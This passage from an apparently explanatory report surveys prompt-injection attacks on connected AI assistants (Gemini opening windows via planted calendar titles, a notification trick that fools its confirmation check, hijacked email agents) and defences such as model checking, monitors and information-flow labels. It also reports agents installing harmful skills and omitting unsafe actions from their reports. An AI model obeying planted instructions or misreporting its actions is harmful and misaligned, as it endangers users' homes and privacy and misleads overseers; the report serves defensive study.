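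SCR-Bench tests this more directly. In 150 cases, Xie and colleagues paired a skill that finds things with one that changes them, in areas such as device control and file permissions. The neutrally worded requests did not tell the agent to build a harmful chain. On average, harm occurred in 33.6% of runs with both skills, 1.4% with only the skill that changes things, and none with only the skill that finds them. The single-skill figures are low partly because a run counted as harmful only if the second skill changed what the first had found.

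The differences between models are more informative, because every model faced the same cases:

| Model | Runs with harm when both skills were available |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% |

The rate for GPT-5.5 was about eleven times as high as for its predecessor. A user who upgraded could therefore end up with a much riskier agent without changing any skills or permissions. Stored rules, by contrast, do the same thing until someone edits them. People can also exploit combinations on purpose by splitting a harmful goal into calls that each look harmless, as *Runaway Reaction* (2026) found with public skills.

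No model in the table is clearly the safest. In another part of SCR-Bench, Xie and colleagues gave agents the chance to install a harmful skill, with or without a favourable report from a separate security-review skill. Five models installed it in an average of 1.1% of trials without the report and 83.9% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cautious when given the report, installing the skill in 25.2% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, which has the lowest rate in the table, installed it every time.

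## What have attackers made connected assistants do?

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a meeting invitation could make Gemini, Google's AI assistant, open a physical window. Gemini was already in public use, and the paper targeted its website, its phone app and the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant. The attacks assume an attacker who knows the victim's email address and can send an email or an invitation, or share a document, but has no access to the victim's accounts or devices.

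### From an invitation to a window

Gemini has a main model, which plans and talks to the user, and helpers (the paper calls them agents) for individual services such as Google Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. Only the main model can start a helper, and it receives the helper's output but not the rest of what the helper has read. Google meant this to stop text in one service from setting off an action in another. But the main model needs the calendar helper's output to tell the user about their meetings, so an event title planted by an attacker still reaches it.

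The window attack had three steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title, and Google Calendar adds it to the user's calendar.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming meetings. The calendar helper passes the titles, including the planted one, to the main model.
3. The user thanks Gemini. The main model follows the planted text and has Google Home open the window.

Google's protections stopped planted text from immediately starting an unrelated helper, so the researchers wrote the text to delay the action until the user's next ordinary reply. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had published this technique earlier. The researchers call this a half-click attack because the user has to do something, but only something that many people do several times a day.

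The first step depends on the user's settings. Google Calendar can automatically add all invitations, only those from known senders, or only those the user has responded to. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people never change the default, but give no data. They also point out that a spouse, a boss or a former friend may already count as a known sender.

The other chains followed the same pattern:

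| Where the planted text was | What the user asked about | What then acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation title | Events | Google Calendar | An event disappeared |
| Invitation title | Events | Google Home | Windows opened, the boiler came on or the lights came on |
| Invitation title | Events | Phone's web browser | The attacker learned the phone's rough location, or a file began to download |
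| Invitation title or email subject | Events or email | Zoom | The phone streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting |
| Titles of two invitations | Events | Phone's web browser | An outside website received the titles of six meetings |
| Email subject | Email | Phone's web browser | An outside website received the subject of a private email |

A list of an assistant's own permissions can leave out actions an attacker can make it take. In the Zoom attack, Gemini didn't need access to the camera because it could open the Zoom app, which already had access. This worked only on Android, where the assistant can launch other apps.

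### No matching rule needed

In the invented household, the stranger's invitation opened the window only because the resident had two rules that happened to connect and the stranger happened to use the word "home". The Gemini attacks needed no such rules because one assistant could both read the calendar and control the window. A resident who had never written a rule would therefore be exposed too.

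If an assistant reads *s* sources that strangers can write to and can take *a* actions, there are *s* × *a* possible connections between them. For example, three sources (email, invitations and shared documents) and 20 actions make 60 possible connections. An IFTTT user would have had to create a rule for each connection and could have deleted the dangerous ones.

Planted text is less reliable than a stored rule. It works only if the user asks the assistant about the right service and the model then treats the text as an instruction. The attacker also has to know or guess which devices the victim has.

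Defenders also benefit, because a company that runs an assistant can block an attack for all its users at once. It can't do that for the invented household's rules, because they work as the resident intended and the platform has no bug to fix.

### Fourteen scenarios and their scores

Nassi and colleagues assessed 14 scenarios in five classes. The table gives their risk rating for each scenario before any new protections.

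| Class | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning: the text affects the current conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning: the assistant saves false information for later | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse: the service that supplied the text also acts | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation: another service acts | Opening windows (critical), turning on the boiler (high), controlling the lights (high) |
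| Automatic app invocation: the assistant opens another app | Streaming video (critical), stealing email data (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical), stealing meeting titles (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

They demonstrated eleven of these themselves. They argued that the same methods would be enough for phishing and the worm, and relied on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger for disinformation.

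They adapted their scoring method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Impact is the worst of four kinds of damage: financial, operational, to safety and to privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The six cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and how much the user has to do. By the researchers' description, the window attack scores

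(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". A table then combines likelihood and impact into a single rating. The window's impact is critical because someone could photograph the resident at home, which the researchers rated as worse than the chance of a burglary.

"Likely" here means that an attack is easy to carry out. None of the six scores measures how many people want to open a stranger's window or how often anyone has tried, so the ratings are a reasonable guide to what Google should fix first, but they don't predict how much harm the attacks will cause.

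According to the paper, 73% of the threats rate from high to critical, but in the table 10 out of 14 do, or 71%. The researchers may have counted the Zoom attack twice, since they carried it out through both an invitation and an email. That would make it 11 out of 15, or 73%.

They also estimated the risk that would remain if Google adopted five protections. These were separating the helpers' contexts, checking inputs and outputs for warning signs, comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without the outside data, asking the user before acting on such data, and preventing one request from starting a series of actions. The researchers assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The likelihood score falls to

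(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

which counts as "unlikely". Six scenarios drop to medium risk, four to low and four to very low.

The researchers made this estimate by judgement rather than by testing the protections. The "unlikely" range ends at an average of 1.2, so one more point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33 and return the window attack to high risk.

### Google's response

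The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond before they published. In June it sent them a statement listing three main changes. Gemini would require explicit approval before risky operations involving a user's data, other apps or devices. It would handle suspicious links more strictly, which addressed the attacks that sent data out through the browser. Google also added classifiers, which are programs meant to detect and filter out planted instructions.

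Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to check that the changes worked, but its statement includes no success rates from before or after. Google also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of their demonstrations.

### Instructions in a notification

The new protections stopped the original technique, but Or Yair, one of the same researchers, soon found a way round them. *Gemini's Secret Affair*, published on 3 June 2026 by his employer, the security firm SafeBreach, describes how he attacked Gemini through phone notifications. On Android, Gemini can read a user's notifications aloud, and Yair found that it could mistake their text for instructions. An attacker could therefore use any app that lets a stranger make a notification appear, including WhatsApp, Slack and text messages.

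The planted text could change what Gemini told the user even when Gemini didn't use a tool. Yair got Gemini to attribute a false message to one of the user's real contacts without knowing the contact's name in advance. People often have notifications read to them while driving, when they can't easily check the screen.

Controlling devices was harder. Gemini refused every time Yair tried the delayed instruction from the earlier study. By trial and error, he worked out that a new check probably compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output, to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission. He then got Gemini to ask for permission in a form the user wouldn't notice, together with a harmless question. The user said yes to the harmless question, and the check accepted that as consent to open the window. Because the user never knowingly saw the real question, the attack is weak evidence of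 how carefully people read ordinary confirmation requests.

Yair could again control windows, the boiler and the lights. He also went beyond the 2025 study by making Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and by setting up a task that would read the user's recent messages every day at 8pm. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so anything planted in it through a phone would also affect Gemini on the user's other devices. His video-streaming demonstration is weaker evidence, because he had to set up the test phone so that a trusted web address led to his own server.

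SafeBreach reported the findings to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks. The fix was on Google's servers, so users had nothing to install. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone has used the technique outside the research. Users can close this route entirely by disconnecting Gemini's Utilities app or withdrawing its permission to read notifications.

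Yair's success also casts doubt on the earlier estimate of what an attacker would need. In its account, SafeBreach doesn't mention him using a cluster of processors or inside knowledge, and he reported the new attack less than two months after Google's June statement. The comparison isn't exact, because Google's changes only partly matched the five protections in the estimate. Yair also had far more experience with Gemini than most attackers would.

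### Sixty-three email agents

Gemini is a single product from a company with large security teams. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of software. They found 104 candidate email agents on the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, and kept the 63 that worked with a test mailbox. They controlled both the attacker's and the victim's accounts, and filled the victim's mailbox with invented private messages. They counted an attack as successful only if it had a visible effect, such as a private email arriving in the attacker's inbox.

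The researchers ran 870 tests on combinations of applications, models and email services. They hijacked each of the 63 applications at least once, and needed fewer than two attempts on average for the first success, but this doesn't mean that all 870 attacks succeeded.

A separate set of 480 controlled trials gives a better idea of the success rate. The trials covered four common software kits for building agents and six models, each from a different developer. In total, 353 attacks (73.5%) succeeded, with rates from 57.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% against DeepSeek-V3.2. The similarity to the Gemini study's 73% is a coincidence, since that figure is a share of scenarios, not attempts.

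| Attacker's goal | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Giving the user a false answer | 79.2% |
| Stealing private email | 76.7% |
| Deleting email or flooding the drafts folder | 70.8% |
| Sending phishing emails to the user's contacts | 67.5% |

Wu and colleagues had tailored their emails to the way mail agents work. Four simple, well-known kinds of planted command succeeded in only 4.6% to 8.1% of trials against the same agents, so a developer who tested an agent only with those commands would conclude that it was fairly safe. The best automated method they compared reached 33.1%. Four popular spam and phishing filters each flagged only 6 to 11 of 120 attack emails.

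Of the 63 applications, 57 carried out actions without asking the user to confirm each one. The other six required confirmation for sensitive operations, which limits theft and deletion but does not stop an agent from giving its user a false answer. The researchers contacted 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk. The findings led to 16 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

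The sample came from public code-sharing sites, so it may not represent the email assistants that most people use. The attacks stayed within email, but they matter for chains across services because other services send sign-in codes and password reset links by email. An agent that can search and forward mail could send these to an attacker, who could then get into another account, although the researchers tested the theft of invented billing records, not reset links.

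### Criminal attempts in 2026

Evidence of attacks on real targets is thinner, and most of it comes from companies that sell security products. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in a public archive that covers two to three billion web pages a month. Most matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the real instructions were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google's post doesn't include the counts. The archive leaves out most social media and all private inboxes and calendars.

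*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also concludes that the web already contains text meant to interfere with AI systems. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam page with hidden text meant to get an AI reviewer to approve its advertising.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools sold by subscription on criminal forums, starting at about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, web pages and calendar invitations with planted instructions. The invitation in Proofpoint's example appeared in the victim's calendar without being accepted, as in the Gemini study. It contained instructions for the agent to upload data and then delete the instructions. Proofpoint considers the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would act on one of the PDF examples. It suspects that criminals have little reason to switch to attacking AI systems while deceiving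 people still works so well.

By October, planted instructions were appearing in fraudulent emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that another firm, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October. The senders posed as company founders or chief executives and sent finance staff invoices for about $88,000. The emails also contained instructions that were hidden from people but readable by an email agent. These emails show that criminals are trying the method, but not that any assistant obeyed the instructions or that anyone lost money as a result.

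Companies, not only criminals, can plant instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud company tried to get local data and operating instructions from AI agents by sending them prompts. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop sending them.

The clearest case with recorded consequences is still the January attack on the coding assistant Cline, which put unwanted software on thousands of computers.

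### How common is the harm?

Demonstrations on researchers' own accounts do not show how often people come to harm. Nassi and colleagues knew which appliances they had connected, chose the wording of the invitation and then asked Gemini the question that would set off the attack. They documented the attacks with videos but did not report how many attempts each one took. A growing number of demonstrations doesn't show how common harm is either, because the number depends partly on how many researchers are looking. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four new demonstrations in about ten days of July 2026. In one, Manifold Security showed that a malicious browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

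The lack of recorded victims is weak evidence of safety, though. Someone who finds a window open may blame a family member or a faulty motor, and someone whose assistant sends out a list of meetings may never find out. Even without an attack, Jha and colleagues' agents left many of their own unsafe actions out of their reports. Searches of the public web would also miss one kind of attacker the Gemini researchers had in mind, such as a former partner who sends one invitation to one person.

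The companies that run assistants could measure this much better than outside researchers. They could count how often planted instructions arrive and check their logs for what the assistant did next. Google's statement on the invitation attacks contains no such count.

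## Can dangerous combinations be found before anything runs?

iRuler's six conflict classes could describe the wasted heat in the invented household but not the danger, because none of them mentions whether anyone is home. A safety property can. This is a statement that should hold whatever happens, such as "no window opens while everyone is away". Model checking, which iRuler uses to look for conflicts, can also look for violations of such a property. It works on a description of the home, so nobody has to wait for a real window to open.

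### One property, state by state

For this property, the model of the household needs four facts: whether the resident is at home, whether the heater is on, whether the room is above 28°C and whether the window is open. Each fact has two possible values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states. The property is

always: not (resident away and window opens)

It concerns the moment of opening, so a resident who goes out and leaves a window open does not violate it. The stranger's invitation leads to a violation in three steps:

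| Step | What happens | Resident | Heater | Room | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thursday, just before two | Away | Off | Cool | Closed |
| 1 | The "home" event starts and Rule 1 fires | Away | On | Cool | Closed |
| 2 | The room passes 28°C | Away | On | Hot | Closed |
| 3 | Rule 2 fires | Away | On | Hot | Open |

One tempting repair is to add a condition to Rule 1, so that the heater comes on only if the resident is at home. That would stop the stranger, but the property would still fail. On a summer day the sun can warm the room past 28°C while the resident is out, and Rule 2 then opens the window without any heater or invitation. A checker that lets the weather do anything will find this route even if nobody has told it that heaters warm rooms. The condition therefore belongs on Rule 2:

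```
when   the room passes 28°C
if     the resident is at home
then   open the window
```

Step 3 can no longer happen, because Rule 2 is the only thing in the model that opens the window, and it now does nothing while the resident is away. The property therefore holds in every state, regardless of what warmed the room or who sent the invitation.

The repair has a side effect. Rule 2 fires only when the temperature passes 28°C. If that happens at four and the resident gets home at six, the window stays closed and the room stays hot. A further rule can fix this by opening the window when the resident arrives and the room is above 28°C. The checker would not have detected the problem, because the property only specifies what must not happen, and even a home with no rules would satisfy it. The resident would have to state the useful behaviour as a property too.

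### Soteria and AutoTap

*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) presents a program of the same name that automates this kind of check for SmartThings apps. The program reads an app's source code, works out which events change which devices, and builds the state model. Numeric values can make the model very large. For example, a thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels together have 4,500 states. But if the code only ever sets the thermostat to 68°F, Soteria needs just two thermostat states, "68°F" and "anything else". To check several apps together, it merges their models wherever they share a device or a setting such as "away" mode.

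The researchers checked 65 apps against 35 properties they had written. Five of the properties apply to any app, for example that one event must not turn the same device both on and off. The other 30 concern particular devices, for example that windows must not be open while the heater is on. Nine apps broke at least one property. All nine were among the 30 apps that users had shared on a forum, and none were among the 35 apps that SmartThings had reviewed.

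Celik and colleagues also examined 28 groups of apps that someone might install together. Three of the groups, with 17 apps between them, broke 11 properties. The researchers constructed an example of how this can happen, in which three apps together lock the front door during a fire. A smoke alarm app turns on a light, a second app treats the light as a sign that someone has come home and changes the home's mode, and a third app locks the door whenever the mode changes.

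The Soteria paper also tests the tool on its own set of 17 apps, written to contain 20 known faults. The tool found 17 of the faults and raised one false warning. It missed an app that leaked private data and another that changed its device permissions while running, but it was not built to check for either problem.

A violation means that an app and a property don't match, and sometimes the property is wrong. When the researchers asked forum users about the nine apps, eight people replied. One of the apps sounded an alarm when a flood sensor was dry, and a user explained that he used it to know when to water his trees at Christmas. Another user suggested that an app that switched lights on and off in an empty home could make it look occupied. Properties can also contradict each other. One of Soteria's properties requires the door to be locked while the user is asleep, and another requires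 it to be unlocked when there is smoke, so no app can satisfy both if there is a fire while the user is asleep.

Most residents could not write properties in a checker's notation. *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) lets novices state what they want from their devices and translates it into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually be true. It then either writes rules that satisfy these properties or repairs the user's existing rules. Its design draws on a study of the properties people wanted to express. In a second study, novices were significantly more likely to express some kinds of behaviour correctly when they used AutoTap. This supports stating goals instead of writing rules, at least for those behaviours, but leaves open whether people think of the right properties in the first place.

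### When the agent writes stored rules

Some agents produce rules instead of acting directly. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a request into immediate commands, a question about the state of the home, or a stored rule on SmartThings. A stored rule has the same form whether a person or a language model wrote it, and it runs without the model once installed, so the older checks apply almost unchanged. In this system, the user reviews the finished proposal once before it goes to the platform, and a checker could run then.

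Rules written by language models need a property check. *FARM* (2026), which also covers such rules, warns that current systems can produce rules that are valid in form but do not match what the user wanted. This check would catch a mismatched rule if it were dangerous but not if it were merely useless.

A language model can also do the checking. SHACR, the system that Marghalani and colleagues tested with and without a map of physical effects, stores the home as a graph. Arrows lead from device functions to what they affect, such as from a heater's heating function to the room's temperature. The model receives the part of the graph for one apartment, looks for conflicts, explains each one and proposes a repair from a short list of permitted changes, such as adding a condition. It may not delete rules or devices, and the user has to approve every change.

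The 70 apartments were simulated, although the rules came from public SmartThings and Home Assistant examples. Of the 203 rules, 88 were involved in a conflict. SHACR found 70 of those 88 and wrongly flagged 20 of the 115 harmless rules. With seven worked examples in the prompt, it found 79 and raised no false alarms, and its score rose from 0.79 to 0.95. The researchers don't expect to see zero false alarms elsewhere, and they are probably right, because they chose four of the examples to target the kinds of false alarm that SHACR had raised on these same rules. Without the graph, the same seven examples improved the model's score only from 0.59 to 0.66.

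SHACR is worse at finding the kind of conflict in the invented household than its overall score suggests. Before the researchers added the examples, it found 89% of direct contradictions, where two rules give one device opposite commands. It found only 52% of the conflicts that run through something like temperature, which links the heater and the window. A language model may also give a different answer the next time. When it finds no conflict, that is weaker evidence that none exists than when a model checker completes its search and finds none, because the completed search covers every state in the checker's model.

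SHACR's test of its own repairs is even narrower. It checks only whether the two rules in question still give contradictory commands to a shared device. The heater rule and the window rule never did, so a repair could pass this test without fixing anything. A repair could also pass while creating a conflict with a third rule. Rerunning a model checker on the whole rule set would be safer, if its model included the room's temperature. Marghalani and colleagues suggest the more limited step of having a formal checker handle direct contradictions and the language model handle the rest.

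### When the agent acts live

A program can examine an agent's connected tools in advance, much as SkillReact did with pairs of skills, even if the agent chooses its steps as it goes and so has no rule set to check. The program lists what each tool can do, using the tool's description, its code or a trial run, and combines the lists for all the tools connected to one agent. It then looks for dangerous combinations, such as Willison's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

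A check needs to pool the tools from all connected servers, because most MCP servers look fairly harmless one at a time. Zhao and colleagues found 121 servers with a tool that brings in outside text, 149 with one that reads private data and 89 with one that can send data out. Only two servers had all three, but a user who connects one server from each group also gets all three capabilities. There are up to 121 × 149 × 89, or about 1.6 million, ways to do that.

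Finding dangerous combinations first requires an accurate list of what the tools can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared two ways of compiling this list on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Scanning the code missed all seven servers written in JavaScript, while running them in a sandbox identified all seven. In another test, scanning the code detected at least one ability in each of 491 samples from a collection of poisoned-tool attacks. Ordinary tools have such abilities too, so this result does not show that scanning can tell a malicious tool from a useful one.

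A more precise approach checks whether data can travel from one operation to another. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) does this for MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, tracing data through the code in both directions. This should rule out some combinations that can't happen in practice. But text passing from one server to another goes through the language model, where there is no code to trace in the same way. A cautious analysis would assume that anything the agent reads can influence anything it does afterwards. It would then flag nearly every useful agent as dangerous, so people would have little reason to act on its warnings.

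The same assumption is much more useful when the check finds no dangerous combination. Suppose we add the agent to the model of the household as a part that may make any call its tools allow, at any time and with any contents. With only mail and calendar tools, it could fill the calendar with "home" events and keep the heater on all day, but with the repaired Rule 2 it could not open the window of an empty home. This conclusion doesn't depend on which language model the agent uses or how persuasive the stranger's message is. It does depend on how the home detects whether anyone is in, because if it used the calendar, the agent could make the resident appear to be at home.

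If the agent also has a tool that opens the window, the property fails because the agent can open it without going through any rule. The check shows that a violation is possible but cannot show how likely the agent is to cause one.

### When the agent has to plan first

An agent can also commit to its steps before it reads anything a stranger might have written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern plan-then-execute. For the earlier request to send today's schedule to John Doe, the plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John Doe, with the email's text left blank. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient. They can still change the email's text, so John Doe might receive a false schedule.

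Since the plan exists before the agent touches any outside data, a program can check it much as it would check a rule. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, built a system that does so in three stages:

1. A language model writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone. It does not know which apps the user has installed, so it invents suitable ones, such as a document loader and a text summariser.
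2. A second stage matches each invented app to an installed one. It judges every pair separately, so an app cannot use its description to get a rival excluded. ACE then checks where the plan would send data.
3. If the plan passes, ACE runs it with each app in its own container and with only the permissions that the app needs.

The check in the second stage uses labels. Each piece of data x has a set of labels L(x), such as {financial}, and each app f has a set C(f) of labels that it may see. The plan may give x and y to f only if

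L(x) ∪ L(y) ⊆ C(f)

A plan that loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for {personal} fails, because "financial" is not in that set. Leaks can also take several steps. Suppose a loop first sends out the contents of a variable and then loads the bank details into it. The first round sends nothing sensitive, but the second sends the bank details. ACE therefore follows the labels around the loop until they stop changing. (CaMeL, a design from the same period, enforces its restrictions while the plan runs.)

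Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 cases in which one app returns planted instructions to use another. The attacker's app never ran, because ACE treats an app's output purely as data and never gives it to the language models that plan the task. The test measured only whether an attacker's app ran, so it does not cover altered contents such as the false schedule. With the best pair of models, ACE completed 75.2% of the users' tasks. Most failures came from failing to match an invented app to the right installed one, and models newer than those from early 2025 might do better at that.

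The main restriction is that the agent cannot add new steps based on what it reads while carrying out the plan, and better models would not change that. For example, the earlier request to carry out an emailed to-do list cannot be planned until someone opens the email. ACE's plans may contain branches and loops, but the planner has to specify them in advance. ACE also handles only one request at a time, with no follow-up. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept such limits because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model. They worked through ten applications and listed plan-then-execute as an option for three: a file management assistant, a database query agent, and an email and calendar assistant.

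Making the plan before reading the calendar would have helped against the attack that made Gemini open a window. A question about upcoming meetings leads to a plan that reads the calendar and displays the result, and a planted event title could not add a call to Google Home. But the attack took effect only after the user's next message, so the protection would last only if the planner also didn't read the planted title when handling that message.

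In the hypothetical household, the stranger's invitation gets past a fixed plan, as it got past a Progent policy, because copying invitations is the agent's task. The labels in ACE's examples would not stop it either, because they record who may see a piece of data, not who wrote it.

### What the model leaves out

All these checks are limited by how accurately they model the home. Soteria links apps that share devices or modes, but not apps that affect each other only through the air in a room. SHACR derives the arrows in its graph from device documentation and the wording of rules, and Marghalani and colleagues warn that poor descriptions can lead to missed conflicts and even unsafe repairs. In their example of the security camera on a smart plug, the graph has to record which plug the camera uses. ACE relies on the user to label every data source, and it will miss a leak from any source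 the user forgot to label.

A missing link makes a dangerous combination look safe, while a wrong one causes a false alarm. Both kinds of mistake were common in the test apartment described earlier. One remedy is to treat anything unknown as possible at any time, as the household's model did with the weather. This guards against missing links but adds false alarms.

Residents are another unknown because they press buttons and open windows themselves. *From Ideal to Real* adds them through fuzzing, which means running a system with many varied inputs and watching for failures. The researchers built a software copy of one room with seven devices and fed it real weather records from 2018 to 2023. A language model playing the resident chose the device settings every 30 simulated minutes. A program checked ten properties every simulated minute, including that the window should be closed in "away"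 mode. Only four properties failed when there was no resident, all involving temperature or humidity. Once residents were simulated, the window property was among the three that seemed most likely to fail.

Fuzzing can find violations but cannot prove there are none, and some of the violations it found may not reflect how people behave. The residents were played by Vicuna and Llama 2, which are old models, and their instructions used a confusing code. For most devices 1 meant "on" and 0 meant "off", but for the window 1 meant "closed" and 0 meant "open", so a model that wrote 0 to shut the window would have opened it.

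Even so, simulating residents reveals a case that the household's property doesn't cover. The stricter property in *From Ideal to Real* forbids an open window in an empty home, no matter how it was opened. A resident who opens the window by hand and then goes out without closing it violates this property, and the repaired Rule 2 doesn't prevent that. The household would need another rule to close the window when the resident leaves.

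## Can a dangerous chain be stopped while it runs?

A check made in advance has to cover every state the home might be in. A monitor that runs alongside the rules and the agent has to consider only the current state, such as whether the resident is out, and it can block a single action. Some monitors guard devices by checking only whether a command's result is allowed, whatever the reason for the command. Others track data and block an action if the text behind it came from the wrong source. The chain in the invented household is hard for both kinds of monitor to handle because it runs partly through text and partly through warm air.

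### Guarding the devices

In 2019, Celik, Tan and McDaniel, in *IOTGUARD*, described a monitor that stands between home automation apps and the devices they control. It works in four steps:

1. Before the user installs an app, a program adds extra code in front of every device command.
2. When an event triggers the app, the extra code reports the event and the intended command to a server, and waits for an answer.
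3. The server adds the report to a graph of what the home's apps have done so far. It joins two apps wherever one changes a device or a mode that the other reacts to.
4. The server searches the graph for a path that breaks a policy, such as "the door must always be locked when the user is not home". If it finds one, the app skips the command. The user can also choose to decide each case personally.

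In one example, a rule switches lights on and off so that an empty house looks occupied. A second app takes the light as a sign that someone is home and changes the home's mode, and a third responds to the new mode by turning on the heater and unlocking the patio door. IoTGuard blocks the third app's commands.

The researchers first tested IoTGuard on 20 apps and applets they had written to contain faults, and it caught all 12 violations. They then ran 35 SmartThings apps and 30 IFTTT applets from the official catalogues in a simulated home with 29 devices, and IoTGuard blocked commands from 11 of the 65. The summary lists 16 blocked states, but the results for the trial of apps running together list 18 for that trial alone. Several of the blocks were trivial, such as stopping a repeated command to turn on a light that was already on. The check added about 90 milliseconds to a response that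 normally took half a second, so speed is not an obstacle.

In the invented household, the resident could enforce the property from the previous section, that no window opens while everyone is away. When Rule 2 tries to open the window on Thursday afternoon, the server blocks the command because the resident is out. It would also block an agent that tried to open the window directly, if the agent's commands also pass through the monitor.

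But refusing a command is not always safe. If one app opens a water valve to feed the sprinklers and another closes it because there is water on the floor, the server has no basis for choosing which command to refuse, so the user has to decide that beforehand. A policy that keeps the door locked during a holiday also locks out the security guard the resident arranged to let in.

A device policy also covers only outcomes that are bad no matter who causes them. If the resident is home on Thursday after all, the stranger's invitation heats the room and opens the window without breaking any policy, because a resident is allowed to do both. To block those actions, a monitor has to know where the command came from.

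### Private and public applets

Data tracking on trigger-action platforms began as a response to a different threat, dishonest applet makers. An IFTTT applet can include a short program, called filter code, that adjusts data as it passes from trigger to action. Users can't see this code, and the applet's maker can change it at any time. In *if this then what?* (2018), Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld showed how a dishonest maker could use filter code to steal data through web links.

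One example is an IFTTT applet that emails the user a map whenever they park their car. The applet's maker adds an invisible image to the email, with the car's location in the image's web address. When the user opens the email, the mail program requests the image from the maker's server, which reveals the location. Another example is an applet that backs up photos to Google Drive. IFTTT passes each photo along as a link, and the maker replaces it with a link to their own server, which keeps a copy and forwards the original. The backup works normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

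*Securing IoT Apps* (Balliu, Bastys and Sabelfeld, 2019) reports that about 30% of applets were open to this kind of theft, in a sample of about 300,000 applets from more than 400 services. An applet counted if its trigger supplied private data and its action could carry a link. The 30% is therefore the share of applets that could be used for theft, and it doesn't show how many makers had used them that way.

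Bastys and colleagues proposed two remedies. The quick one classifies each applet as private or public. A private applet may read private data, but it may not send anything to a place outsiders can observe, and it may build links only through functions the platform controls. A public applet may send data anywhere but may not read private data.

This is close to Willison's advice not to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. His list adds untrusted content because an attacker who wants to misuse an agent first has to get text in front of it. That text serves the same purpose as the filter code on IFTTT, which a dishonest applet maker writes directly. Under Meta's 2025 "Rule of Two", an agent working unsupervised should have at most two of three similar properties, but the third includes changing things as well as sending data. The household's agent has all three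 under Meta's version, since it reads strangers' mail, has access to a private calendar and adds events to it.

A strict split also blocks harmless combinations. The parking email might include the car maker's logo, which is also an image from an outside server but reveals nothing about the location. The researchers' slower remedy tracks the data through the filter code and blocks only links that depend on something private. They tested such a monitor on 60 applets, 30 of them insecure. It caught all 30 and raised one false alarm, on code they describe as artificial.

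The monitor also catches code that copies a secret without assigning it, for instance by comparing each letter of a driver's name with every letter of the alphabet and recording the matches. A harder case is an applet that emails a parent when the children get home. Even a fixed logo in that email leaks information, because the request for the image reveals to the logo's server that someone has arrived. The monitor therefore allows no outside links for applets like this one.

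### Labels for an agent

A monitor can follow a value line by line through filter code, but it can't do this through a language model. Labels for agents therefore start from the same cautious assumption as the advance checks, that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, reduces the damage by dividing the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. The other extracts values from untrusted text but has no tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this record before each call.

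Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, wanted to keep the usual arrangement, in which an agent chooses each call after seeing the last result. Their system, FIDES, gives every piece of data a label with two parts: the set of people who may read it, and whether it is trusted or untrusted. These correspond to the secrecy and integrity levels that the IFTTT studies used. When the agent combines x and y, the result gets

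readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

trust(x and y) = the lower of trust(x) and trust(y)

The sign ∩ means "people who are in both sets". If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both documents.

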